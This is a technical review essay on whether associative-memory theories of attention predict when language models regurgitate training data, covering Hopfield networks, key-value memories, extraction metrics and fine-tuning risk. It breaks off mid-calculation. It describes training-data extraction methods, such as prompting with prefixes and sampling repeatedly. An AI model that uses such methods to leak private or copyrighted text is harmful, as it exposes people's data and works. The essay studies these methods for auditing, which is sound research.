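# Do memory-retrieval theories of attention predict when models regurgitate training data?

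## What attention retrieves, and what counts as regurgitating training data

Memory-retrieval theories of attention treat the transformer, the standard neural-network design for large language models, as an associative memory, which returns a stored pattern when it receives part of that pattern or a cue linked to it. The theories focus on attention, an operation in which the transformer compares a query with a set of keys and returns the content attached to the best matches.

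Language models also reproduce passages of their training text, sometimes word for word, which researchers call regurgitation. Memory-retrieval theories of attention and research on regurgitation both use terms such as storage, cues and recall, so it is natural to expect the theories to predict regurgitation. The empirical question is whether researchers can use such a theory to predict which texts a given model will reproduce from its training data.

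An answer would help people who train models. Companies often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own emails, records or code. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, point out that these datasets are often private but small and fully under the company's control, so staff could remove risky texts beforehand if they could identify them. Mistakes cost more in pretraining, the first and much larger stage. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, imagine an engineer with a few documents that a model must not memorize. A false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a miss wastes a full training run and leaves a model that may leak the documents.

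Auditors of finished models would also benefit, because they currently need to know which text to look for. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) concluded that a correct privacy audit probably requires prompting a model with its own training data, because they knew of no other way to find the less accessible memorized text.

### How a transformer produces text

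A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "talked" can be split into "talk" and "ed" (MIT course notes, *Transformers*, 2024). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a left-to-right form of the model, which takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token.

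A separate procedure picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always yields the same continuation. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably continue "once upon a" with "time". Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the output varies.

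Gradient descent sets a model's weights, the numbers that govern its computation. A large model has billions of them. At each position in a training text, the model assigns some probability to the token that actually comes next. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that probability, then adjusts every weight slightly to raise it. No step copies a document into a particular place, and every other document changes the same weights. The training objective still favours copying. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) observes that a model that perfectly reproduced its training set would, in a narrow sense, have solved its assigned problem.

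### Attention as a lookup

Each transformer layer contains an attention part and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). In the attention part, three trained matrices turn each token's vector into a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

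$$o=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

The dot product *q·k* is large when the two vectors point the same way. The dimension of a key is *d*. The softmax turns scores into weights.

This example uses the prompt "Anna lives in Oslo. Ben lives in Rome. Anna's home is" and assumes that earlier layers have already added some information about who lives in each city to that city's vector. The query at the last token is (2, 2, 0, 0). The lookup below uses invented numbers and only three of the earlier tokens.

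| Token | Key | q·k | q·k/√4 | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0.867 | (10, 0) |
| Rome | (2, 0, 0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.117 | (0, 10) |
| in | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | (0, 0) |

The output is about (8.7, 1.2), which is mostly Oslo with a little Rome. Doubling the scores before the softmax would raise Oslo's weight to 0.98. The inverse temperature, here 1/√*d*, multiplies the scores and sets how sharply the softmax concentrates on the best match. Attention entropy, −Σ *a* ln *a*, is a common measure of this concentration and is low when a few tokens have most of the weight. It is 0.44 in the example, compared with 1.10 for three equal weights.

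A transformer runs many such lookups in parallel. Each is an attention head with its own three matrices, so each head has its own addressing scheme and its own space of values (Poggio, 2026, *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*).

The MLP layer then processes each token position separately. In its simplest form it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(0,\;k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

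where the *k*'s and *v*'s are rows of two weight matrices. The shape is familiar. An input meets a list of keys, and the layer returns a sum of the values whose keys match. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, accordingly treat attention and MLP layers as two versions of the same device.

### The prompt and the weights

The two formulas are similar, but their keys and values come from different sources, which determines how each can relate to training data. An attention head computes its keys and values from the current prompt and the text generated so far. Zhong and colleagues call this a short-term contextual memory, since the computer caches the keys and values while generating text and discards them afterwards. Gradient descent sets an MLP layer's keys and values during training, and they are then the same for every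 prompt.

In the worked example, the head could return "Oslo" only because Oslo was in the prompt. A novel from the training set is usually not in the prompt. When it isn't, no attention head has a key for any of its sentences, and anything the model retains of the novel is stored in its weights.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, "repeat after me" prompts with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. The model reproduced both sets at equal rates. Someone who had tested only the training passages could have mistaken copying from the prompt for memory.

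Attention layers may still play a part in regurgitation, because the matrices that produce queries, keys and values are also weights shaped by training. For instance, a head might respond to the opening words of a much-repeated software licence in a way that makes the model more likely to produce the rest. The distinction between information from the prompt and information from the weights is therefore not the same as the distinction between attention and MLP layers, and only experiments can show which weights are responsible for reproducing a given text.

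In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) took pairs of equal-length prompts with different right answers and replaced the keys, values or both from one prompt with those from the other. When they swapped only the keys, the models gave the right answer only about 30 to 40% of the time. Swapping only the values made the models give the other prompt's answer in 50% of cases for OLMo 2 and 90% for Qwen 2.5, and swapping both did so every time. These results fit the idea that keys serve as an index and values as content. But swapping both is more or less the same as replacing the prompt that the query attends to, so the changed answer reveals little about where in the weights the model stores the fact it produces.

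### Three families of theory

One family of theories treats attention as a modern Hopfield network, an associative memory whose update rule is the softmax-weighted average given above. John Hopfield's original 1982 model settles step by step from a corrupted cue into a stored pattern. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, stresses that the softmax version came later, and Poggio considers the classical networks only distantly related to the transformer, because they complete patterns and do not map keys to separate values. Alemanno (2026), in *Attention over noisy examples*, studies generalization and memorization in one recent variant. The stored patterns in a Hopfield account of attention are literally the items in the prompt. Extending the account to training data requires the extra assumption that training examples can take the place of those items, which may or may not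 hold for a trained language model.

Another family of theories places the memory in the model's weights, which store key-value pairs learned in training. Dinh and colleagues trace the idea to 2021 work by Mor Geva and others, who found that keys in MLP layers match recurring patterns in language. The main difficulty is crosstalk. If the keys overlap at all, a query returns the wanted value plus small amounts of many others, which act as noise. Zhong and colleagues calculate that, for the simplest store of this kind with random keys, the ratio of noise to signal is proportional to the number of stored pairs and inversely proportional to the length of the keys. These theories address training data directly and lead to predictions about quantity.

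The third family, cue-based retrieval theories, comes from psychology. These theories hold that a reader who needs an earlier item in a sentence, such as the subject of a verb, matches a set of cues against everything in memory at once. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference in Human Sentence Processing*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) map the query to the cues, the keys to the features of items in memory, and the attention scores to the items' activation. They also note that GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads and so would perform 144 retrievals at every word, far from what the psychological theory describes. In *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) use a form of attention entropy to link such models to how difficult people find a sentence.

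Most of that work concerns words in the current sentence, which for a language model means the prompt. Dinh and colleagues apply the idea to training data using the encoding specificity principle, the finding that recall succeeds to the extent that the cues at retrieval overlap with those present at learning. They collected book passages for which their models, given 512 tokens, could reproduce the next 40 exactly. They then set the attention keys of words characteristic of each book to zero. In OLMo 2 13B, doing this in every head sharply reduced recall, while doing it to random words had little effect. In that model at least, distinctive words in the prompt seem to act as cues to something stored in the weights.

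*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) combines the families. It proposes that attention heads pass on information about which sequence is under way, and a key-value memory in the MLP layers supplies the stored continuation. On this view, attention doesn't store the training text but is necessary for reproducing it. The number of heads, and the number of features each can convey, limit how precisely the model can identify a sequence.

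### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

A model has memorized a training text if it gives that text far higher probability than comparable text it was not trained on. The comparison is essential because some text is easy to predict. When Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2 models on passages from a dataset not used to train them, the models still completed about 6% correctly, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. Scoring training texts and similar texts outside the training data by the same procedure distinguishes memorization from this kind of predictability, and Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues have turned this comparison into a calibrated statistical test.

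A model regurgitates when it outputs a memorized sequence word for word, or nearly so, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction is deliberately getting a model to output such a sequence, usually by supplying its opening tokens (the prefix) and checking what follows (the suffix). Cooper and Grimmelmann call memorization a "back-end" phenomenon because it is a property of the trained model, and they call regurgitation and extraction "front-end" because both depend on a prompt.

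Cooper and Grimmelmann use the example of the lawsuit that the *New York Times* filed against Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper presented long passages of its articles that GPT-4 had reproduced, with only scattered changes, when prompted with the articles' openings. OpenAI answered that such prompts were misuse and not typical of its users. That answer concerns extraction and leaves open whether the articles are in the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model able to produce the articles must contain them in some form.

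Measuring regurgitation requires a stricter definition. A sequence is *k*-extractable if a model under greedy decoding, when prompted with the sequence's first *k* tokens, reproduces the next *k* exactly. Biderman and colleagues use *k* = 32, and Borkar and colleagues use 50. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists another definition based on whether a person without access to the training data could construct a successful prompt, and one based on how likely the text is to appear at least once in *n* attempts.

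A memorized text may not be extractable, for example because the prompt is too short. In a sample weighted towards repeated passages, Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% from a model with 6 billion weights when they supplied 50 tokens of context, and 65% when they supplied 450, so the model had memorized passages that the shorter prompts failed to extract.

The usual test, which relies on greedy decoding, can also miss text that a model would reproduce under sampling. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage of *The Great Gatsby* for which Llama 1 13B's greedy continuation differs slightly from the book. The passage therefore fails the test, although sampling would produce the exact wording about once in seven tries (a probability of 0.143).

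The remaining reason is that the probability of a whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.95 will sample the full suffix only about 8% of the time. At 0.6 per token, the chance falls below one in a hundred billion, though greedy decoding would still get every token right. Such small probabilities can be evidence of memorization if the model gives unseen text even lower ones. By that standard, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues find that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book is likely to be generated verbatim within 100,000 queries. The least probable of the memorized passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

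### What a theory would have to predict

A theory of retrieval could be right about memorization and wrong about extraction, or right about totals and useless for any particular document. Five questions keep these apart:

- Which texts does the model reproduce?
- How many can it reproduce, and what sets the limit?
- Under which prompts do they appear, counting the length of the prefix, its exactness and the number of attempts?
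- From which components do they come: which heads, which MLP layers, at what depth?
- What does deletion achieve? If engineers try to remove a text by unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if the text had not been in its training set, can anyone still recover the text, and what else does the model lose?

An answer counts as a prediction only if it is available before the measurement. Identifying the attention head responsible for a passage already known to be memorized may be useful, but it comes too late to help an engineer decide whether to train on that passage.

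A prediction should also beat simple methods that involve no theory of attention. One of them is to count how often a text occurs in the training data; *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training dynamics, concludes from several lines of research that verbatim memorization takes substantial repetition. Another is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of *T* tokens it is

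$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 20 means that it was on average as unsure as if it had 20 equally likely options. Borkar and colleagues add two more cheap signals, namely how far a compression program can shrink the text and how much a single step of gradient descent improves the model's prediction of it.

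Raw accuracy is a poor way to score these predictors because memorization is often rare. When Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a million sequences of general web text, it memorized 0.015% of them, so a predictor that never flagged anything would have been right 99.985% of the time. Recall (the share of memorized texts that a method flags) and precision (the share of flagged texts that the model memorizes) are more informative. Recall matters more for an engineer with a few dangerous documents.

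## When attention, read as a Hopfield network, returns a single stored example

A softmax lookup returns a weighted average of everything in its memory, so it reproduces a single item only if that item has nearly all the weight. Research on Hopfield networks shows when this happens and when the lookup instead returns a blend that matches none of the stored items.

### From Hopfield's network to attention

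A Hopfield network assigns an energy, a single number, to each of its possible states. As *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (2023) explains, each memory is a local minimum of the energy, and the network retrieves a memory by moving downhill from the query to the nearest minimum. In John Hopfield's 1982 version, a state *s* is a list of *d* entries, each +1 or −1. For stored patterns *x*₁ to *x*ₚ, the energy and the update rule are

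$$E(s)=-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{P}(x_i\cdot s)^2,\qquad s^{\text{new}}=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{P}(x_i\cdot s)\,x_i\Big)$$

The update multiplies each stored pattern by its match with the current state, adds up the results and keeps only the signs (*Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories*, 2025). Interference between patterns, called crosstalk, limits how many the network can store. If patterns have *d* = 100 entries and the state is one of the stored patterns, its match with itself is 100, while its match with an unrelated pattern is typically about 10 or −10. A few unrelated patterns do no harm, but many together can flip entries. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) puts the limit at about 0.138*d* patterns if small errors are acceptable, or about 14 here.

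In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square in the energy with a higher power, *n*. In the example, squaring makes the right match count 100 times as much as each wrong one, and the fourth power makes it count 10,000 times as much. Capacity then grows in proportion to *d* to the power *n* − 1. A year later, Mete Demircigil and others used an exponential instead and got a capacity of 2 to the power *d*/2. At that load, however, the network can no longer repair a damaged cue, because the region around each pattern where recovery works shrinks to nothing.

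All these networks had binary states, which gradient descent cannot train. Ramsauer and colleagues let states and patterns take any real values and defined the energy of a state *ξ* as

$$E(\xi)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{P}\exp(\beta\,x_i\cdot\xi)+\frac12\,\xi\cdot\xi+\text{constant}$$

The first term, the log-sum-exp, is low when the state matches at least one pattern well. The second stops the state from growing without limit, and *β* is the inverse temperature. Differentiating the energy gives

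$$\nabla E(\xi)=\xi-\sum_i p_i x_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(\beta\,x_i\cdot\xi)}{\sum_j\exp(\beta\,x_j\cdot\xi)}$$

and one full step downhill gives

$$\xi^{\text{new}}=\xi-\nabla E(\xi)=\sum_i p_i x_i$$

Ramsauer and colleagues show that a full step does not overshoot and raise the energy. They split the energy into its quadratic term, which curves upwards, and its log-sum-exp term, which curves downwards. A tangent to a curve that bends downwards never falls below it, so replacing the log-sum-exp term with its tangent at the current state gives an upper bound on the energy. This bound is lowest at Σ *pᵢxᵢ*.

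The new state is a softmax-weighted average of the stored patterns. If the state is a query, the patterns are keys, and *β* is 1/√*d*, then multiplying the new state by a value matrix gives the output of an attention head.

The match is exact for that one calculation but looser for a working transformer. In the derivation, the values are the keys multiplied by a matrix, whereas a transformer computes keys and values separately. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (Masumura and Taki, 2025) points out that using separate matrices removes the assumption used to prove that energy always falls. A transformer also takes just one step before passing the result to a layer with different weights. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) treats each layer as a single gradient step on an energy function, not as a process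 that settles into a minimum. So the equivalence doesn't show that a language model settles into stored texts the way Hopfield's network does into stored patterns.

### Averages, clusters and single patterns

If the update does run repeatedly, it can converge to one of three kinds of fixed point: the average of all the patterns, the average of a cluster of similar patterns (a metastable state), or a point close to a single pattern. Which one it reaches depends on *β* and on how similar the patterns are.

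For example, take four arrows of length 1 that point in the directions 0°, 20°, 180° and 200°, and use the 0° arrow as the query. The weights after one step are:

| *β* | 0° | 20° | 180° | 200° | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.273 | 0.225 | 0.227 | Close to the average of all four |
| 5 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.000 | 0.000 | A blend of the two neighbours |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | Almost exactly the 0° arrow |

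Separating the two neighbours takes a much higher *β* than separating the two pairs. Ramsauer and colleagues measure how well separated a pattern is by Δ, its match with itself minus its best match with any other pattern. For the two neighbours, Δ is only 0.06. When a query is close enough to a stored pattern, the retrieval error shrinks in proportion to exp(−*β*Δ), so one step is enough if *β*Δ is large. The result is still approximate, as *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) emphasizes, because the fixed point approaches the stored pattern only as *β* tends to infinity.

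Ramsauer and colleagues also proved that the number of random patterns a network can store grows exponentially with *d*. They count a pattern as stored if a sphere surrounds it within which every starting point leads to the same fixed point, and no two spheres overlap. The guaranteed number depends heavily on *β*. In one of their settings, with *β* = 1 and a 0.1% chance of failure, it is about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and more than 100 trillion in 128. At attention's usual *β* of 1/√128, it is only about 100. The result also assumes random patterns, which are nearly always far apart, whereas two editions of the same contract would have a very small Δ.

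In *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*, Alswaidan and Varner (2026) prove that attention entropy falls steadily as *β* rises. For random patterns of length 1, they place the change from averaging to retrieval at roughly *β* = √*d*. In a simulation with 16 patterns in 64 dimensions, where √*d* is 8, the change was gradual and centred on a *β* between 5 and 10. By the same argument, if the vectors have length √*d* instead, the change should occur near *β* = 1/√*d*, the standard setting in transformers. A standard head with random keys of that length would therefore operate between averaging and retrieval, and small changes in the lengths of its queries and keys could move it towards either.

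Ramsauer and colleagues examined BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They counted how many tokens made up 90% of each head's attention weight. In the lower layers, many heads spread that weight over more than half of the tokens. The middle layers contained many broad heads, but also many narrow ones that put 90% of their weight on at most 1/32 of the tokens, or 16 in a passage of 512. Heads in the last layers mostly fell in between. Most heads therefore appeared to average over clusters. The stored patterns were the tokens of the passage that BERT was processing, not passages from its training data.

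### Noisy training examples as keys

The Hopfield results so far are about recalling patterns that are themselves the right answer. Machine learning usually starts from imperfect examples and tries to learn what they have in common. *Attention over noisy examples* works out what one attention step does in that case.

The model has *K* hidden originals, called archetypes, each a list of *N* entries that are +1 or −1. The attention layer receives *M* noisy examples of each archetype, but not the archetypes themselves, and uses all *KM* examples as both keys and values. The examples are not labeled by archetype. Each entry in an example matches the archetype with probability (1 + *r*)/2, where the quality *r* runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect copies. The query is a new noisy example. The layer takes one attention step and keeps the sign of each entry. It has generalized if the output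 is close to the archetype, and memorized if the output is close to one of the keys.

The quantity *ρ* = (1 − *r*²)/(*Mr*²) measures how little information the *M* examples together give about their archetype. With *N* = 1000, *K* = 100, *M* = 16 and *ρ* = 0.2, *r*² is 0.238, so about 74% of each example's entries match its archetype. The layer has 1,600 keys. The query's dot product with the 16 keys from its own archetype averages 238, with a standard deviation of 28. For the other 1,584 keys it averages 0, with a standard deviation of 32. The keys from the query's own archetype therefore have clearly higher scores, and *β* determines how strongly that difference affects the attention weights.

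When *β* is very low, the softmax spreads its weight almost evenly, so the 16 right keys get about 1% of it and the other archetypes drown them out. This is the crosstalk regime. It ends at about

$$\beta_{\text{lo}}=\frac{\ln[(K-1)(1+\rho)/\rho]}{2Nr^2}=\frac{\ln 594}{476}\approx 0.013$$

Above this value, the layer averages the examples of the right archetype. Each example has errors in different places, so averaging 16 of them removes most of the errors, as a majority vote would.

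When *β* is higher still, the weight collapses onto one example. The condition is

$$\beta\sqrt{N(1-r^2)}\approx\sqrt{2\ln M}$$

The left side, *x*, is the standard deviation of the scores within one archetype's examples, multiplied by *β*. If the scores follow a bell curve, taking exponentials shifts most of the weight to keys that score about *x* standard deviations above the average. Among *M* keys, the highest score is only about √(2 ln *M*) standard deviations above the average. Once *x* exceeds √(2 ln *M*), there are no keys where most of the weight would fall, and nearly all of it goes to the few highest-scoring keys. This is the freezing transition of the random energy model, a simple physics model of disordered materials. In the worked case it occurs at *β* = 2.35/27.6, or about 0.085.

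The pooling window therefore runs from about 0.013 to 0.085. These are the results of simulations with the same settings:

| *β* | Weight on the right archetype's examples | Output entries that match the archetype |
|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 19% | 93% |
| 0.019 (best) | about half | 96% |
| 0.2 and above | nearly all | about 77% |

The output is already good at the lower edge, even though 81% of the weight is on the wrong archetypes, because that weight is spread over 99 of them and their contributions largely cancel. At high *β*, the layer returns a single noisy example of the right archetype, including that example's errors. The change is gradual. At the collapse threshold, the weight is still spread over the equivalent of about three of the 16 examples, and the layer returns the nearest key alone only when *β* is a little over twice the threshold.

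Further simulations in *Attention over noisy examples* varied *N* from 250 to 4,000. Both edges moved as the formulas predict, so the ratio of the upper edge to the lower one rose from about four to about ten. The theory was less accurate after the collapse, where it overestimated the overlap with the archetype (on a scale from −1 to 1) by up to 0.13. Unless the examples were very informative (*ρ* below about 0.06), repeating the attention step led to a training example, even where a single step would have recovered much more of the archetype. In this model, stopping after one step, as a transformer layer does, helps prevent memorization.

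If a language model did store training texts as keys, the theory would make some predictions about which ones it reproduces. A text would be at risk at any *β* above the crosstalk regime if it had no similar texts to blend with. Near-identical copies would also be at risk, because with *r* close to 1, pooling them returns the wording they share. The theory classifies this pooling as generalization, but here it would be regurgitation.

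### Real images and trained keys

The collapse is a failure with randomly generated archetypes, but not with real categories. *Attention over noisy examples* repeats the test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The keys were 256 training images from each of ten classes, and the layer classified a test image by adding up the attention weight on each class.

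The best accuracy was 90% on MNIST and 80% on Fashion-MNIST, versus 71% and 62% for a method that compares each image with one majority-vote prototype per class. On both datasets, the best *β* was more than twice the collapse threshold. At these values, the weight was on the equivalent of only about 3 of the 256 digits in a class, or 10 of the 256 garments. People write a 7 in several ways, so a few close neighbours are a better guide to a particular 7 than an average of all of them. Good performance on varied data may therefore require a setting that counts as memorization in this theory, and natural language is surely more varied than handwritten digits.

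So far, the keys were deliberately set to exact copies of training examples. Another experiment started with one random key per training example and used gradient descent to adjust both the keys and *β*. The layer was trained to restore each example from a corrupted copy. For the noisier datasets (*r* up to 0.5), the keys that received the most attention became almost identical to training examples, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.99. The learned *β* was between about half and twice the collapse threshold, and above it for 12 of 21 datasets. With the learned *β*, the overlap with the archetype was a median of 0.11 lower than in a layer that stored the examples directly and used the best *β*. Resetting *β* by hand removed almost all of this difference. The training task explains the learned *β*, since the best way to restore an example is to attend to its own key.

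This is the most suggestive result in *Attention over noisy examples* for language models, because their training also rewards exact reproduction. But the experiment gave the layer one slot for every training example, and a language model has far too few parameters for that.

A head with the standard *β* of 1/√*N* would not collapse in this model either. The left side of the condition would be √(1 − *r*²), which is at most 1, while the right side is at least 1.18 for two or more examples. A trained head could still collapse by lengthening its queries and keys, which has the same effect as raising *β*. The number of dimensions also matters. With *M* and *ρ* as in the worked case, but 64 dimensions and 10,000 archetypes, the formulas put the end of crosstalk at 0.36 and the collapse at 0.34, so there is no pooling window. *Attention over noisy examples* leaves tests on trained transformers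 to future work, because with learned query and key matrices the scores are no longer simple overlaps between examples.

### Keys from the prompt

The theory is hard to apply mainly because a language model's attention keys come from its prompt. In an extraction test, a head that attends almost entirely to one key therefore returns the value for one prefix token, not the missing suffix.

The collapse result directly describes copying from context. For example, if a prompt contains several similar addresses, a head might blend them at a moderate *β* and pick out one at a high *β*, even if none of the addresses were in the training data. Low attention entropy is therefore evidence that a head is attending to something specific in the prompt, but it doesn't by itself show that the model has memorized anything.

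Ramsauer and colleagues built both kinds of memory. One type of layer takes its stored patterns from the current input, and they identify it with transformer attention. Another holds a fixed set of patterns, which can be the training set. They used the second type to predict the properties of drug molecules, with the training molecules as the stored patterns, and achieved the best results to date on two of four datasets. Alemanno's three regimes could apply directly to a layer like that.

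The nearest equivalent in a language model is the MLP layer, which some theories treat as a store of training pairs. But the simple MLP layer described earlier has no softmax, so a strong match doesn't reduce the weight of a weak one. The collapse condition depends on that reduction, so applying it to MLP layers would require a new derivation.

### In-context denoising

*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) treats the prompt as the memory and examines what attention should do with it. A small transformer was given a prompt of 500 clean vectors drawn from one distribution, followed by another vector from the same distribution with random noise added, and had to remove the noise. The distribution changed from prompt to prompt, so remembering earlier prompts did not help.

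For vectors of equal length, they proved that the best possible estimate, as the prompt gets longer, is

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\sum_t X_t\exp(X_t\cdot\tilde{x}/\sigma^2)}{\sum_t\exp(X_t\cdot\tilde{x}/\sigma^2)}$$

where the *X*'s are the clean vectors, *x̃* is the noisy one and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. This is softmax attention with *β* = 1/*σ*², or one step down a Hopfield energy in which the prompt's vectors are the memories. The formula gives the inverse temperature a practical meaning: the noisier the query, the more widely the head should average.

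Training from random weights produced heads close to this solution. When the vectors formed clusters and the noise variance was 0.1, the learned *β* was about 5.1. The theoretical value for perfectly tight clusters is 10, but both values lay in the same region of low error. Smart and colleagues also show that more steps can make the estimate worse, because the state may drift to a distant minimum that no longer depends on the query. The single-step estimate was better than any one vector from the prompt.

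These results help explain why transformers can use attention once per layer without retrieving anything exactly. They concern artificial vectors in 16 dimensions and a transformer with one layer and one head. Smart and colleagues did not test text or try to extract training data. Zhong and colleagues apply a similar interpretation to language models, treating learning from a prompt as a series of updates to an associative memory. Their prediction also concerns prompts. They argue that the memory may stop changing as the prompt grows, which would make such learning less effective.

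### Training texts as attractors of the whole network

*Beyond Scaling Laws* (2024) aims to explain how models memorize their training data. It treats the training samples as patterns stored by the entire transformer, and each block of layers as an approximate search for the nearest pattern. It describes each block with an energy function based on distances, then uses a technique called majorization-minimization to combine these into one energy function for the whole network. A memorized text would then be an attractor, a state that nearby inputs converge to.

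This would cover the case that theories of prompt memory leave out, but it assumes much of what it would need to show, namely that the samples are already stored and well separated. Training data contain many quotations, templates and revised versions of the same page, which are not well separated and matter a great deal for regurgitation. The framework also doesn't identify the weights that hold a given sample.

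Its main predictions are about the dataset as a whole. Under certain conditions, the lowest achievable cross-entropy loss (the average of −ln *p* over the correct tokens) is about 1, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7. The loss is close to 0 on a passage that a model reproduces reliably, but a limit on the average doesn't indicate which passages those are. A later version of *Beyond Scaling Laws* adds that the best number of parameters for memorizing well-separated patterns grows as the square of the dataset's size, so twice the data could require up to four times the parameters.

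The 2024 experiments examined the losses of models trained on datasets of different sizes, including transformers trained on 2 million tokens, and the distances between GPT-2's internal activations. They did not prompt a model with the openings of training texts and check the continuations. The later version describes NeuralDB, a system that can edit 10,000 facts in a language model. Editing chosen facts is a different task from predicting which texts a model will reproduce without being edited.

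The energy picture also appears in research on image generators, where the stored patterns are training images. For transformers, *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* is more modest than *Beyond Scaling Laws*. It measures how transformers memorize random binary sequences and finds that they learn to memorize new sequences faster. It then reproduces that part of their behaviour in a dense associative memory with a limited attention channel. A model can't guess random sequences from general knowledge, so correct recall must come from memory. The sequences also lack the near-duplicates and stock phrases that make real text hard for a theory of separate attractors.

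## How many training facts a transformer's weights can hold

Gradient descent adds key-value pairs to a model's weights, so we can use the mathematics of associative memory to estimate how many facts a weight matrix can hold before they interfere with each other.

### How gradient descent writes a memory

Much of a transformer consists of linear layers, which multiply an input vector *x* by a weight matrix *W*. When a layer processes the training input *xₜ*, backpropagation (the algorithm that traces the model's error back through its layers) produces an error signal *eₜ*. This is the direction in which the layer's output should have moved, scaled by the learning rate. Gradient descent then adds the outer product *eₜxₜ*ᵀ to the matrix. An outer product is a grid of numbers in which row *a*, column *b* contains the *a*-th entry of *eₜ* times the *b*-th entry of *xₜ*. After *T* training inputs,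 the matrix and its output for a new input *x* are

$$W=W_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t x_t^{\top},\qquad Wx=W_0x+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t\cdot x)\,e_t$$

The second equation is the dual form of the layer. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace it to work from the 1960s and restate it in terms of attention. The training inputs are the keys and the error signals are the values. The output is the sum of the values from all of training, each weighted by how similar its key is to the current input. Like the simple MLP layer, the dual form has no softmax.

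Suppose a layer's weights start at zero and it trains on two inputs, (1, 0) with the error signal (2, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) with the error signal (0, 1). If the first input appears again, the layer outputs 1 × (2, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (2, 0.6). The 2 is the stored value, and the 0.6 is crosstalk from the other pair.

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) derives the values for the case where the layer's output directly determines the prediction and the token vectors stay fixed. Each update strengthens the link between the input and the correct next token in proportion to the model's remaining error. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, the update has a strength of 0.8. At a probability of 0.95, the strength is 0.05, a sixteenth as much. Further training on a passage the model already predicts well therefore changes the weights little.

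Attention layers contain this kind of memory too, because the matrices that produce queries, keys and values are linear layers. Irie and colleagues describe attention as retrieving first from the training inputs, through these matrices, and then from the prompt, through the softmax.

Irie and colleagues also write that "nothing is forgotten" in the dual form, since the sum includes every training input, but the individual pairs can't be read back out of the matrix. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 17 million entries, and training a large model may add trillions of pairs to it, so many different training histories would produce the same matrix. The identity also requires plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, rescales the update to each weight separately, so the result is no longer a simple outer product. Irie and colleagues tested their analysis on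 small image classifiers and recurrent language models, not on transformers.

### Signal and crosstalk

The following toy calculation estimates when one pair stands out from the rest. All keys *k* and values *v* are random vectors of length 1 with *d* entries. Pair 1 appears *n* times in training, the other *P* − 1 pairs appear once, and each appearance adds one full outer product:

$$W=n\,v_1k_1^{\top}+\sum_{i=2}^{P}v_ik_i^{\top}$$

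Given the key *k*₁, the model picks the value *vⱼ* with the highest score, *vⱼ* · *Wk*₁. The right answer scores about *n*. Two different random vectors have a dot product of about 1/√*d*, positive or negative, so a wrong answer picks up noise from two main sources:

- Its own key overlaps slightly with *k*₁, which adds about 1/√*d*.
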